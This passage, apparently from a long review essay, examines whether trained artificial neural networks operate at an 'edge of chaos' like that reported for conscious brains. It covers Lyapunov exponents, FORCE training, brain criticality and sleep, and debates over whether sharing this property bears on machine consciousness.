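where η is the learning rate, B is the number of images per step and α is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over to the next. Doubling the learning rate therefore brings the network to the edge in half as many passes. If the weights had grown by random drift, A would have been proportional to η² instead.

Test loss was lowest near J² = 1, but the weights kept growing and the network moved into the chaotic phase. Weight decay could prevent this. With a decay strength of 0.00009, the network ended at the edge of chaos and had its highest test accuracy.

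In this experiment, training moved the network across the edge of chaos, and only a well-chosen weight decay kept it at the edge. This separates the second claim from the third, but the support for the third is limited. Overfitting also increases with training time, so test loss has to reach its minimum somewhere along the path. The minimum fell near J² = 1 for one small network and one dataset, and it might fall elsewhere with more data.

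Jalan and colleagues describe a similar result in an LSTM, a type of gated recurrent network. As its weights grew during training, the network crossed between order and chaos several times. Its loss on new data was lowest at the first crossing into chaos and had smaller dips at later ones. They caution that such dips can also accompany a change from one chaotic attractor to another.

### Tasks with their own time scales

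A trained recurrent network has to retain information for as long as its task requires, so training may move it toward the edge of chaos or away from it. Engelken and colleagues predict that a network trained on long delays will have some Lyapunov exponents close to zero, because directions in which differences fade slowly carry the memory. A task with short delays doesn't need such directions. Two studies of trained networks, *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) and *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* (2022), report that the link between the exponents and performance depends on the task. The later one adds that it is hard to know in advance which features of the spectrum will matter.

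Some networks do approach the edge without a penalty. Mastrovito and colleagues found that training moved the exponents of digit-reading networks toward zero. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) trained networks of damped oscillators over nine different time spans. Too little damping makes such a network unstable, and too much erases its memory of past inputs. The measured stability limit was a damping of 0.121. After training, the damping values clustered around this limit but ranged from 0.07 to 0.23, or from about half the limit to almost twice it.

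Training a network to produce a fixed pattern removes chaos altogether. One method, FORCE, starts with a chaotic network, feeds the readout's output back to all the units and continually adjusts the readout weights to keep the output close to the target. The feedback is equivalent to adding u_i·w_j to the recurrent weight from unit j to unit i, where w_j is the readout weight of unit j and u_i is the strength of the feedback to unit i.

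Engelken and colleagues used FORCE to train their sine-wave network. The trained network had a stable rhythm, so its largest Lyapunov exponent of zero did not mean it was at the edge of chaos. In Fournier and Urbani (2023), *Statistical physics of learning in high-dimensional chaotic systems*, a simplified chaotic model also came closer to an attractor the longer FORCE ran.

The training method, as well as the task, can affect how far from the edge of chaos a network ends up. Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to respond to a pulse with an oscillation of changing frequency. Training with full-FORCE, a variant of FORCE that adjusts all the recurrent weights, gave a more negative largest Lyapunov exponent than training with FORCE.

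A trained network can also be stable for one input and chaotic for another, so a single exponent can't show where it is relative to the edge of chaos. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) trained ten networks to follow a particular path of activity after a particular input. Before training, small differences grew at a rate of about 7 per second. Afterward, they no longer grew along the trained path in nine of the ten networks. Outside the trained period, the average rate was still between 2 and 3 per second. Eight networks were chaotic there, and two had settled into cycles.

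### Evolution

Matzner trained echo state networks without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm to design their recurrent connections, and compared them with random networks. Each of five runs kept a population of 150 candidates for 2,000 generations and selected for low error on a memory task and on NARMA, the benchmark that Boedecker and colleagues used. Most evolved networks had exponents between −0.3 and 0, and the runs produced almost no chaotic networks.

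| Best network of each kind | Largest exponent | Memory error | NARMA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.415 |
| Random, connections only between neighbors | −0.15 | 0.010 | 0.417 |
| Evolved | −0.27 | 0.009 | 0.412 |

The two networks with local connections were further from the edge of chaos than the fully connected one, but their memory errors were more than 20 times smaller. The differences on NARMA were not statistically significant. The evolved network had 383 connections, compared with more than 23,000 in the fully connected one.

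A network can remember well far from the edge of chaos. Suppose the first of 100 units copies the input, and each later unit copies the previous activity of the unit before it. The network stores the last 100 inputs perfectly, which is the most that 100 units can store. But any difference between two copies of the network that receive the same input disappears after 100 steps, so the largest Lyapunov exponent is minus infinity. Random networks need slowly fading activity to remember, while a network with suitable wiring can instead pass a signal from unit to unit. The evolved network's sparse, local connections may work partly this way.

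Matzner's random networks performed best near the edge of chaos, so closeness to the edge is a reasonable guide to performance when the connections are random. It is a worse guide after a search has found better connections.

### Learning rules that move the edge

Learning can also change the edge itself. Du and Huang (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity alters the nature of chaos transition in neural networks*, studied the 1988 model with Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. They added (k/N)·tanh(x_i)·tanh(x_j) to each weight, where k is the strength of learning. Together, these changes add k·q·tanh(x_i) to the total input of unit i, where q is the average squared output of the units.

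In a silent network q is zero, so learning adds nothing. Once activity is strong, each unit's output reinforces itself. When k is below 0.8, activity grows smoothly from zero as the gain increases. When k is above 0.8, activity jumps, and chaos begins at a gain below 1. Because the change is abrupt, this kind of edge is not a critical point.

Simulations of 1,000 units only partly agreed with the theory. At low gain and with strong learning, the exponent was negative where the theory predicted chaos, because many stable patterns of activity coexist there with chaos that eventually dies out. The theory also assumes that connections change instantly, unlike real synapses. Fournier and Urbani modeled connections that change more slowly and found that Hebbian learning could reduce chaos or freeze the activity completely.

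Du and Huang found that two other rules change how strong the chaos is above the edge but leave the edge at g = 1 and the transition continuous. One rule adds feedback from a readout, as in FORCE, and the other adjusts connections to keep units near a target level of activity. In simulations with strong feedback, however, the exponent was negative at g = 1.2, so a gain above 1 did not always produce chaos.

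Other rules are designed to reach a critical state. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (2026) describes a local rule that moves deep networks to a common critical regime from either side. Gradient descent has no such rule unless someone adds a term like Vock and Meisel's.

### The edge of stability

The similar phrase "edge of stability" refers to the learning process, not the network's activity. Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is ½·s·w², where s is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − η·s)·w at each step. If η is 0.1 and s is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w overshoots zero but still approaches it. If s is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the magnitude of w grows without limit. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 here.

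A real network's loss has a curvature in every direction the weights can change. The largest, called the sharpness, is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that sharpness rises during training and then levels off near this boundary at all reasonable learning rates, while the loss keeps falling over the long run. This holds when every step uses all the training data. With the usual small random batches, sharpness doesn't settle at one value, though the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it.

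Halving the learning rate moves the stability boundary from 20 to 40 without changing any weights, so the network responds to every input as before. A network can therefore be at the edge of stability while its activity is deep in the ordered phase or chaotic.

Researchers have also looked for chaos in the path that the weights take during training, by comparing two runs that start from almost the same weights. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) found signs that such runs diverge at a large learning rate where the loss still converges. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that networks reached 90% accuracy in the fewest passes at learning rates where nearly all the local exponents of this path were positive. A positive exponent here means that the two runs end with different weights, but both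 networks could still have stable activity.

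## Criticality set by designers and criticality regulated by brains

Designers typically choose a network's gain or weight variance once, before training, and usually freeze its weights when training ends. Any process that brought the network near an edge of chaos stops at that point. Brains, by contrast, keep adjusting themselves. Neuroscientists report that the brain's distance from criticality changes with sleep, arousal and activity, and that internal processes restore it after a disturbance. If this regulation is part of what matters for consciousness in brains, a network tuned only once could be missing that part even if its largest Lyapunov exponent is exactly zero.

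### How a brain could regulate itself

The neuroscientist Keith Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew ask in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* whether development, plasticity and other processes all converge on one set point. A set point is the value to which a regulated system returns after a disturbance, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. They argue that criticality is such a set point, according to The Transmitter (2025), which interviewed them.

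The most popular candidate for the regulated quantity is the balance between excitation and inhibition. Stronger inhibition makes each spike trigger fewer others, which lowers the branching ratio. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, changed the strength of inhibition in the cortex of rats while stimulating their whiskers. As inhibition changed, cortical activity ranged from weakly correlated with small fluctuations to strongly correlated with large ones. The cortex could distinguish the widest range of stimulus strengths in the state they identified as critical. The rats were under anesthesia throughout, so by this measure a cortex can be near criticality in an animal that isn't awake.

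Evidence from people is less clear. Sochan, Archibald and Weber (2026), in *Does the brain's E:I balance really shape long-range temporal correlations?*, scanned the visual cortex of 18 adults at rest and during a nature documentary. They found no relationship between the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory transmitters and the Hurst exponent, which measures how long fluctuations in a signal stay correlated and is often used as a sign of criticality. The exponent rose during the film, but the ratio didn't change. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the sample was small and almost half of the signal measured for the inhibitory transmitter probably came from other molecules. Transmitter concentrations also don't show how strongly synapses are acting.

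Homeostatic plasticity is a slower mechanism that changes connections to keep activity within a certain range. Sugimoto, Yadohisa and Abe (2025), in *Network structure influences self-organized criticality in neural networks with dynamical synapses*, simulated a simple version with 10,000 spiking neurons. In one of their settings, every connection gains 0.002 in strength at each time step and loses a tenth of its strength whenever the neuron sending signals through it fires. A connection of strength 1 therefore keeps the same average strength when that neuron fires on 2% of the steps. Connections weaken if neurons fire more often than this and strengthen if they fire less often.

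A network that approaches a critical point through internal rules like this shows self-organized criticality. The rule doesn't hold the network exactly at the critical point, and it can fail. With these settings, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an upper cutoff in randomly wired and modular networks. In three other kinds of network, including one with a few highly connected hubs, the same rule produced extra avalanches much larger than the power law predicts, which Sugimoto and colleagues compare to epileptic seizures.

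*Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo* (2019) provides evidence that brains regulate criticality in living animals. The researchers recorded from the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days and, during that time, deprived them of visual input. Avalanche statistics moved away from the critical pattern and returned to it within 48 hours. They recovered more than 30 hours before neurons began to restore their firing rates, so the recovery wasn't a side effect of firing rates returning to normal. Simulations suggested that changes in inhibitory connections were responsible.

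Brains may regulate their activity to a point slightly below criticality. *Self-organization to sub-criticality* (Priesemann, 2015) found that spiking in awake rats, cats and monkeys resembled a subcritical state, which leaves a margin against runaway activity. *Multiscale criticality measures as general-purpose gauges of proper brain function* adds that exact tuning would be fragile and that the benefits of criticality may persist slightly below the critical point.

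Most of these findings concern avalanche criticality. A mechanism that keeps the branching ratio near 1 could still leave a network strongly chaotic, as in Kanders and Stoop's simulation.

### Sleep and prolonged wakefulness

To test whether sleep restores criticality, Hengen's laboratory recorded cortical neurons in eight rats for 10 to 14 days. The team measured deviation from criticality as the gap between two estimates of how avalanche size grows with duration, one taken directly from the avalanches and the other calculated from the exponents of the size and duration distributions. The gap grew while the rats were awake and shrank when they slept. Keeping the rats awake for longer widened it without changing average firing rates. The gap also predicted the timing of sleep better than slow-wave activity did, although slow-wave activity is the standard index of the need for sleep. In WashU's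 article on the study, Hengen describes restoring "an optimal computational state" as the central purpose of sleep.

Beggs's coin flips also satisfy this relation between exponents, with a gap of 0.03, so a small gap doesn't prove that the cortex is critical. The evidence for regulation is that the gap changed with the rats' sleep and waking.

In *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept 26 young adults awake for 36 hours. They analyzed seven functional MRI scans per person, which track brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. They counted a small brain region as active when its signal was at least 2.1 standard deviations above its own average. For each second, they divided the number of active regions by the number active one second earlier, then averaged these ratios to estimate the branching ratio. It rose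 from 0.98 on the first morning to 1.08 after 36 hours.

After a night without sleep, the ratio was 1.18 in the visual network and 1.19 in the network for touch and movement, but it stayed near 1 in the limbic network, which contributes to emotion and memory. The ratio rose and fell with participants' ratings of their sleepiness, but its link to lapses of attention was weaker and not statistically significant.

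The team chose the threshold of 2.1 to produce a value near 1 on the first morning, so that value isn't evidence that a rested brain is critical. The later rise doesn't have this problem, but the measured ratio is hard to interpret as a true branching ratio. If activity grew by 8% every second, it would increase a hundredfold in a minute. An average of ratios can also exceed 1 when activity isn't growing. If the number of active regions alternates between 10 and 20, the ratios alternate between 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25. Sleep loss also made activity in different parts of the brain more correlated, so larger shared fluctuations could have raised the ratio without each burst of activity triggering a larger one.

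Zhang and colleagues propose that inhibition weakens during prolonged wakefulness. In their model of 1,000 neurons, inhibitory connections lost 1% of their strength per hour and inhibitory neurons became harder to activate. The model reproduced the general course of the changes, but it output the strength of fast rhythms rather than a branching ratio. Zhang and colleagues report no scan after the participants slept for 12 hours, so the study shows a drift away from the starting value but not a return to it.

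Other work supports the link between sleep and criticality. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* reports that slow correlations in EEG weaken as people stay awake. In the model in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, outside stimuli disrupt criticality and spontaneous activity restores it. Sleep could restore criticality in the same way.

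These results fit poorly with the idea that a brain is more conscious the closer it is to avalanche criticality. The participants were still conscious after 36 hours awake, and the rats' cortex returned toward criticality during sleep, when consciousness often fades. The changes over hours may reflect the condition of the connections, while the difference between waking and sleep depends on faster processes.

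### Changes within seconds

Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline can change the excitability of large parts of the cortex within seconds. They come from groups of cells deep in the brain whose activity varies with arousal. In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found several overlapping groups at different distances from the critical point. Activity linked to arousal was the closest. A single measure of distance from criticality for a whole brain may therefore hide large differences between its parts.

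Tasks also affect how close a network is to criticality. *Self-Regulated Dynamical Criticality in Human ECoG* compared 11 people at rest and while they moved a finger on cue. A linear model of their cortical signals had slightly more unstable patterns at rest, and the difference was significant in nine people. Avalanche sizes didn't differ consistently between the two conditions. In the model in *Adaptive proximity to criticality underlies amplification of ultra-slow fluctuations during free recall*, gain rises from 0.94 to 0.96 during a memory task, which brings the network closer to the critical point but still below it.

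Individual neurons and synapses also regulate themselves. A neuron that receives a constant stimulus gradually fires less (spike-frequency adaptation). A synapse that transmits many signals runs low on transmitter and weakens for a while (short-term depression). Richner, Dervinis and Lundstrom (2026) argue in *Adaptation modulates effective connectivity and network stability* that the brain needs such mechanisms because a fixed balance of excitation and inhibition can't keep a network near the edge of chaos. Each new stimulus activates a different set of neurons, and the connections among them may be more or less stable than those among the previous set.

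They tested this in artificial networks of 300 neurons. They simulated 25 random sets of connections, each with a random stimulus, and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent over short periods before and during the stimulus. The table shows how much the exponent typically changed.

| Mechanisms in the network | Median change during the stimulus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.46 | 0.035 |
| Spike-frequency adaptation | +0.38 | 0.0012 |
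| Short-term depression | −0.08 | 0.31 |
| Both | +0.04 | 0.47 |

The exponent also changed little when depression acted alone, so depression accounts for most of the stability. Richner and colleagues argue that adaptation is still useful because it keeps depression from making the network too stable, but this table has no test of that. A non-significant change in 25 networks also doesn't prove that the exponent stayed the same. The experiment does show that an artificial network can keep its distance from the edge of chaos roughly constant when its input changes, without anyone adjusting its connections.

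### How input sets the distance

Neurons grown in a dish fire in strong bursts separated by near silence, whereas the cortex of a living animal is continuously active. Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) found this puzzling because both networks presumably have similar neurons and plasticity rules. In *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics*, they attribute the difference to the greater input that the living cortex receives.

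A branching process with input shows how this works. If h neurons fire at each step because of input from outside and each active neuron activates m others on average, the average number of active neurons A satisfies A = m·A + h. Therefore

m = 1 − h/A.

Suppose that homeostatic plasticity keeps A at a fixed target. If outside input causes 10% of the spikes, the connections must adjust until m is 0.9, and if it causes 1%, until m is 0.99. As the input disappears, m approaches 1 because the network has to produce all of its activity itself. The plasticity regulates only the firing rate, but together with the input it also sets the distance from criticality.

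In 2020, Cramer and colleagues used this effect in a spiking network on a neuromorphic chip, whose electronic circuits imitate neurons and synapses. The network had local plasticity, meaning that each connection changed according to signals available at that connection. The network moved closer to criticality as its input weakened. Measures of its information processing were highest at the critical point, but only complex tasks that required a long memory benefited, and performance on simple tasks was worse near criticality. A brain that always returned to the same distance from criticality would therefore be well suited to some tasks and poorly suited to others.

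Input can also move a network across the edge of chaos without plasticity. In *Multi-tasking via baseline control in recurrent neural networks*, Ogawa, Fumarola and Mazzucato (2023) studied a random recurrent network with fixed connections. Each unit received a constant baseline input, drawn from a normal distribution, that represented signals from elsewhere in the brain about arousal or movement. In one example, the average baseline was 0.5, half the level at which units respond most steeply. The network was stable when the standard deviation of the baselines was 0.2, chaotic at 0.4 and stable again at 0.9.

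This happens because the network is chaotic only if enough units are on the steep part of their response curve. When the baselines are almost identical, few units are on the steep part. A wider spread of baselines moves more units there, but a very wide spread pushes many of them onto the flat ends of the curve. Constant inputs can therefore create chaos as well as suppress it.

For some baselines, the network can be either stable or chaotic, depending on its starting state. If the baselines change slowly, the network tends to stay in the same regime, so its behavior depends on its history as well as its weights and present input. Ogawa and colleagues used these regimes to make one network switch between two decision tasks. Its memory was best at boundaries where a Lyapunov exponent crossed zero. The researchers chose the baselines, so the network's distance from the edge depended on its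 conditions, but the network did not regulate that distance.

The normalization layers of deep networks also adjust activity automatically. Unlike homeostatic plasticity, they act immediately and leave the weights unchanged.

### Does regulation belong to the property?

On one view, regulation only explains how brains come to be near criticality. Hengen and Shew's proposal fits this view, since it has many mechanisms leading to one set point. Similarly, a room can be at the same 20 °C because of a thermostat or the weather. Comparisons between waking and anesthesia also concern the brain's state at a particular time. Toker and colleagues calculated their index of chaos from ten-second stretches of activity, which can't reveal a process that takes 48 hours. If someone could block slow plasticity for a minute, the brain's activity would probably hardly change, and there is little reason to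 expect the person to lose consciousness.

If this view is right, a network that someone tuned once can have the same property as a brain, provided its dynamics match in the relevant way. It would keep the property only while its input stayed suitable. For example, Schuecker and colleagues' network with a gain of 1.48 is at the edge of chaos under one level of noise and becomes chaotic when the noise stops.

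On the other view, the relevant property includes regulation. *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness* centers on self-organization, and Popiel and colleagues suggest that consciousness may arise from the brain's tendency to organize itself toward criticality. A network with carefully chosen weights would then lack an essential feature, self-regulation, however close to zero its exponent was. Vock and Meisel's penalty, which keeps a network near the edge during training, wouldn't provide it either, because the penalty stops acting when training ends. In this respect, a small chip with working plasticity would be closer to a conscious brain than a large network with frozen weights.

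Regulation can't be enough for consciousness, however, because physicists also use self-organized criticality to describe sandpiles, and Sugimoto and colleagues' simulated neurons follow a simple rule for strengthening and weakening connections. Supporters of this view would have to say what else consciousness requires. They would also need evidence that losing regulation affects consciousness even when the momentary dynamics stay the same. Studies of sleep and anesthesia don't provide this evidence, because they don't vary regulation and momentary dynamics separately.

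Some theories that mention self-regulation describe a property that a system has at a given moment. Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, link the mind's capacity for self-monitoring and "autonomous self-regulation" to internal susceptibility, a system's sensitivity to its own earlier states. They argue that internal susceptibility is highest at criticality. A recurrent network with fixed weights can have high internal susceptibility, so this kind of autonomy doesn't require a mechanism that restores criticality after a disturbance.

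The distinction between a state and its regulation is also less clear for fast mechanisms. In Richner and colleagues' networks, the levels of adaptation and depression are part of the network's state and change as quickly as the activity they regulate. Removing them would change the Lyapunov exponents immediately. Yet a designer chose the strengths and time constants of these mechanisms once, as one might choose a gain, so a network tuned once can also regulate itself. One can test whether it does by changing its input and checking whether its largest Lyapunov exponent returns to its earlier value.

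## The argument that artificial networks share the conscious brain's property

The argument for a shared property has three premises:

1. Conscious brains operate near the edge of chaos.
2. Some artificial networks also operate near an edge of chaos.
3. "Edge of chaos" refers to the same property in both cases.

Those networks therefore have the property that some neuroscientists attribute to conscious brains. Whether the networks are also conscious depends on what the property does in a brain.

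### Who makes the link

Researchers who connect the two fields usually claim less than this. Toker and colleagues reason from artificial networks to brains. They write that deep networks, echo state networks and networks of tiny wires process information best "precisely at this specific critical point", and they present the cortex as another example. "Precisely" is too strong for reservoirs, since Carroll found some that worked better further from the edge of chaos. Toker and colleagues also assume the third premise by placing networks with loops, networks without loops and physical devices at one critical point.

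Vock and Meisel call criticality a "substrate-independent principle of intelligence", which is a claim about performance, not consciousness. They are more cautious in their methods section, where they describe calculating an exponent across layers as "exploring an analogy" with dynamical systems. They also place the cortex's critical state between chaotic activity and activity that dies out, which combines one side of the edge of chaos with one side of the avalanche critical point.

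Ghavasieh and colleagues conclude that brains and artificial networks share universal features. Their evidence mainly concerns the transition between silence and lasting activity in untrained networks. They don't generally expect a trained network to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales.

### Five systems compared with the waking cortex

The third premise depends on which features count as part of the property. According to Toker and colleagues, the waking cortex is slightly on the chaotic side of a transition from periodic to chaotic activity. Its activity is ongoing. Brains also regulate their distance from criticality, although most of the evidence for this regulation concerns avalanches. The table compares five systems with this description.

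| System | Zero exponent over time | Ongoing activity | Same kind of transition | Same side as waking cortex | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, r ≈ 3.57 | yes | yes | yes, from cycles to chaos | yes, if r is slightly higher | none |
| Free-running chaotic reservoir, g just above 1 | almost | yes | partly, from silence to chaos | yes | none |
| Driven recurrent network | depends on the input | yes, while input lasts | partly, from following the input to chaos | usually not | rare |
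| Feedforward network at initialization | no, only zero growth per layer | no | by analogy | neither side, if on the critical line | none |
| Trained feedforward network | no, only a growth rate per layer | no | by analogy | yes by Vock and Meisel's measure | none after training |

None of the artificial networks matches the cortex in every column. The logistic map, a single equation, matches it in all but the last.

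A looser standard is more natural, because the definition of the edge of chaos doesn't specify what the regular activity looks like. By this standard, the logistic map, the free-running reservoir and the driven network can all share the cortex's property, if the cortex has it. A feedforward network has only a mathematical counterpart of this property, because its activity ends at the last layer. The third premise is therefore plausible for recurrent networks but weak for feedforward ones, which make up most of the networks in Vock and Meisel's survey.

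### The stable side and the chaotic side

Engineers usually keep a reservoir on the stable side of the edge. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that a chaotic waking cortex may seem to contradict work on artificial networks, which has mostly avoided chaos because some learning algorithms fail in chaotic recurrent networks. They answer that other algorithms, including some based on Hebbian learning, work in such networks.

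They also cite an analysis in which memory peaks at the edge of chaos and declines more slowly on the chaotic side than on the periodic side. A system that can't tune itself exactly to the edge would then remember more if it erred toward chaos. But memory fell steeply beyond the onset of chaos in Boedecker and colleagues' reservoirs and in Schuecker and colleagues' driven networks, so the advantage probably depends on the network and the kind of memory.

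Toker and colleagues' better answer is that input can temporarily stabilize a chaotic network. Neurons' responses vary less from trial to trial once a stimulus arrives, and also when a person consciously perceives it. Attention seems to have a similar effect. Toker and colleagues therefore suggest that conscious perception may coincide with activity closer to the edge of chaos. Random networks with a gain slightly above 1 can respond to input in a similar way. But variability could also fall for other reasons. In a stable but noisy network, for example, a strong stimulus could push neurons toward their maximum firing rates, where noise has less effect.

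Toker and colleagues call the question of which side of the edge of chaos the waking brain is on "far from settled", and suggest that the answer may vary between regions. The suprachiasmatic nucleus, which keeps the body's daily rhythm, needs very regular oscillations. CA3, a part of the hippocampus, may recall memories by settling into fixed points, which would rule out chaos there. Even if the first premise holds for slow cortical waves, it may not hold for other parts of the conscious brain.

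### A property that one equation has

If a single equation can have the property, having it may mean very little. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a general objection of this kind, the small network argument. If a network of a few units can satisfy a theory's criterion for consciousness, the theory's supporters must accept either that the network is conscious or that the criterion is incomplete.

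Some systems that nobody would call conscious would still qualify if supporters added requirements that the logistic map fails, such as many interacting units and a mechanism that restores the critical state. In *Simulating neural network criticality and resource dynamics with Rydberg gases*, Mischke, Ott and colleagues (2026) used atoms in an ultracold gas to represent neurons. An excited atom allows a laser to excite other atoms at a certain distance from it, so excitation spreads in avalanches. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 1.72 and 2.31. Average size grew as duration to the power 1.77, close to the 1.82 expected from those two exponents.

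The gas also has a simple form of regulation. Atoms gradually drop out, much as firing uses up a neuron's resources. The team replaced them at a steady rate, and their choice of rate set the level of activity. Gases that started at different densities reached that same level after about 20 milliseconds. The gas is an example of avalanche criticality, not the edge of chaos, but it shows that many interacting parts and regulation don't make criticality rare.

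*May the 4C's be with you*, a review of complexity measures in brain research, describes power-law avalanches in slices and cultures of rat cortex, though few people think a slice of cortex in a dish is conscious.

One can answer the objection by accepting its consequence. Algom and colleagues base their theory on Spinoza, who held that mind and body are two aspects of one reality. They argue that near-critical brain activity and conscious experience are "the very same phenomenon", and they define consciousness as any mental aspect of any bodily activity. On that definition, every physical system has some mental aspect, and criticality is a candidate measure of how rich that aspect is. A network's consciousness would then not be unusual, since even a chair would have a mental aspect.

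The other answer is that the edge of chaos is only one ingredient of consciousness. This avoids the objection, but the argument then can't show that a network is conscious unless its proponents specify the other ingredients.

### The program and the chip

Most artificial networks are programs. A Lyapunov exponent calculated from a network's equations describes the program, but the chip that runs it responds differently to small disturbances. A logic gate treats any voltage within a certain range as a 1 and passes on a clean 1, so a slight change in voltage disappears at the next gate, whether the simulated network is stable or chaotic. But if a disturbance flips a stored bit and the network is chaotic, the error can spread to almost every number in the simulation.

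A simulated network's Lyapunov exponent also depends on whether time is measured in the program or on the chip running it. A random network with a gain of 1.1 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds has an exponent of about 0.5 per second of simulated time. If a computer runs the simulation 100 times faster than real time, the exponent is about 50 per second of real time. While the program is paused, nothing diverges. Only an exponent of exactly zero is the same at every speed.

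According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical hardware rather than the program it runs. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to pairs of systems, one of which was a simple computer that exactly simulated the other. They concluded that a computer might simulate even the neurons of a human brain without having the person's experience.

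In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe one such pair. The simulated system has four on/off units that form a single complex, the theory's term for a set of units with maximal integration. The computer has 117 units, including a clock and registers for the data and program, and needs eight updates to simulate one step of the four-unit system. The computer as a whole has an integrated information of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the team replaced the four-unit system with one that follows a different rule, the simulated system's causal structure changed substantially, while the computer's stayed simple and much the same.

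By this reasoning, simulating a network at the edge of chaos wouldn't give a computer the network's causal structure. The result depends on accepting integrated information theory, and the calculation covers one very small computer. Marshall and colleagues argue that the computer's bottlenecks would remain however far it was scaled up, and that treating groups of components as single units doesn't help.

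Computational functionalists reject the distinction the objection relies on. They hold that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. They can support this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond identically. The person's behavior, including what they say about their experience, never changes, so it is hard to say when consciousness would disappear. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations of this experiment to argue against the claim that conventional computers can't be conscious, though without endorsing functionalism.

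A functionalist can add that every exponent describes a system at some level of detail. Toker and colleagues applied their test to slow waves summed over very many neurons, not to individual cells. An artificial network's program may be as legitimate a level of description as those waves.

But functionalism supports the argument only if closeness to the edge is part of the relevant computation. Two networks can make identical decisions but have different exponents, as when an engineer rescales a classifier's final layer. An unrolled recurrent network gives the same outputs as the original without any ongoing activity. The unfolding argument, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* cites, uses this equivalence against theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. If the original were conscious and the unrolled copy weren't, both would still give the same reports,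 so no experiment that relies on reports could tell them apart. Anyone who says that an exponent over time matters but a growth rate across layers doesn't faces the same problem.

The chip objection is weaker for hardware whose own electrical activity has edge-of-chaos dynamics, such as the nanowire networks that Toker and colleagues mention. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic computers could be conscious and propose testing them with the same calculations. These computers would still not be conscious under biological naturalism, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes as the view that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate.

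### The dispute over brain criticality

Some defenders of the first premise extend it well beyond consciousness. In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that brain imaging can measure how close a brain is to criticality. A slide presentation from the National Academies, citing Hengen and Shew's review, states that the brain must be near criticality to perform most of its functions. It describes criticality as a balance between stable and unstable dynamics, which is closer to the edge of chaos than to the avalanche definition.

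If Hengen and Shew are right, a healthy brain is near criticality whatever it is doing. That would support the first premise but weaken the link to consciousness, because many brain functions, such as controlling breathing, continue in deep sleep and under light anesthesia.

In *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) dispute that the brain needs to be near a critical point. Like Destexhe and Touboul, they argue that power laws and the relation between avalanche exponents don't prove criticality. They add that the exponents differ from study to study and often depend on how researchers divide the recording into time bins.

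Sipling and colleagues propose that slowly changing resources produce the power laws. A neuron uses energy and neurotransmitter when it fires and needs time to replace them, so its current supply depends on its recent activity. They call this a form of memory and argue that it can link the activity of distant neurons over a range of conditions. In one simulated sheet of cortex, avalanches followed power laws when the time scale of the resources was between about 25 and 82 times that of the activity. Below this range there was little activity, and above it activity never stopped. A brain in this phase would show power laws even if it were far from the phase's boundary.

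This also gives a different explanation for why avalanche statistics recovered in the rats that researchers had deprived of visual input. The deprivation would have disturbed the slow resources, and the power laws would return once the resources had built up a new record of activity, without any mechanism needing to steer the cortex toward a critical point.

Sipling and colleagues propose an experiment to decide between the two accounts. A chemical called 2-deoxyglucose slows energy production, so gradually adding it to cultured neurons should lengthen the time they need to recover. The power laws should soon break down if the neurons are at a critical point, but persist if they are in a wide phase. Until someone runs the experiment, the wide phase is a possibility that fits the data but is not established, because the evidence for its width comes from models.

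Their criticism applies mainly to avalanche research. Toker and colleagues make a similar criticism of power laws, and their chaos test doesn't use them. The cortex could be in a wide phase with long-range correlations and still be near the edge of chaos. But Toker and colleagues also present their finding as a more exact version of a widely supported hypothesis, and the finding loses some of that support if the avalanche evidence has another explanation.

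Better measurement may not settle the matter quickly. In a November 2026 editorial, Erdi and Ribeiro still ask what would count as definitive evidence of criticality. They describe a study by Li and colleagues in which the choice of time bins and the signal processing heavily distorted the measured exponents, even though the network's dynamics were fixed. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics*, a 2025 review, calls assessing the evidence "particularly challenging".

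### What sharing the property would show

If all three premises are true of some recurrent network, the conclusions we can draw from them depend on how the edge of chaos is related to consciousness in brains.

Edge-of-chaos dynamics may be only a correlate of consciousness, meaning that they accompany it in human brains and help doctors recognize it there. Marshall and colleagues point out that research on such correlates shows where consciousness occurs in the brain, but not whether other substrates could support it. For example, people lose consciousness if their body temperature falls far enough below 37 °C, but the fact that a bath has the same temperature as a conscious person is no reason to think the bath is conscious.

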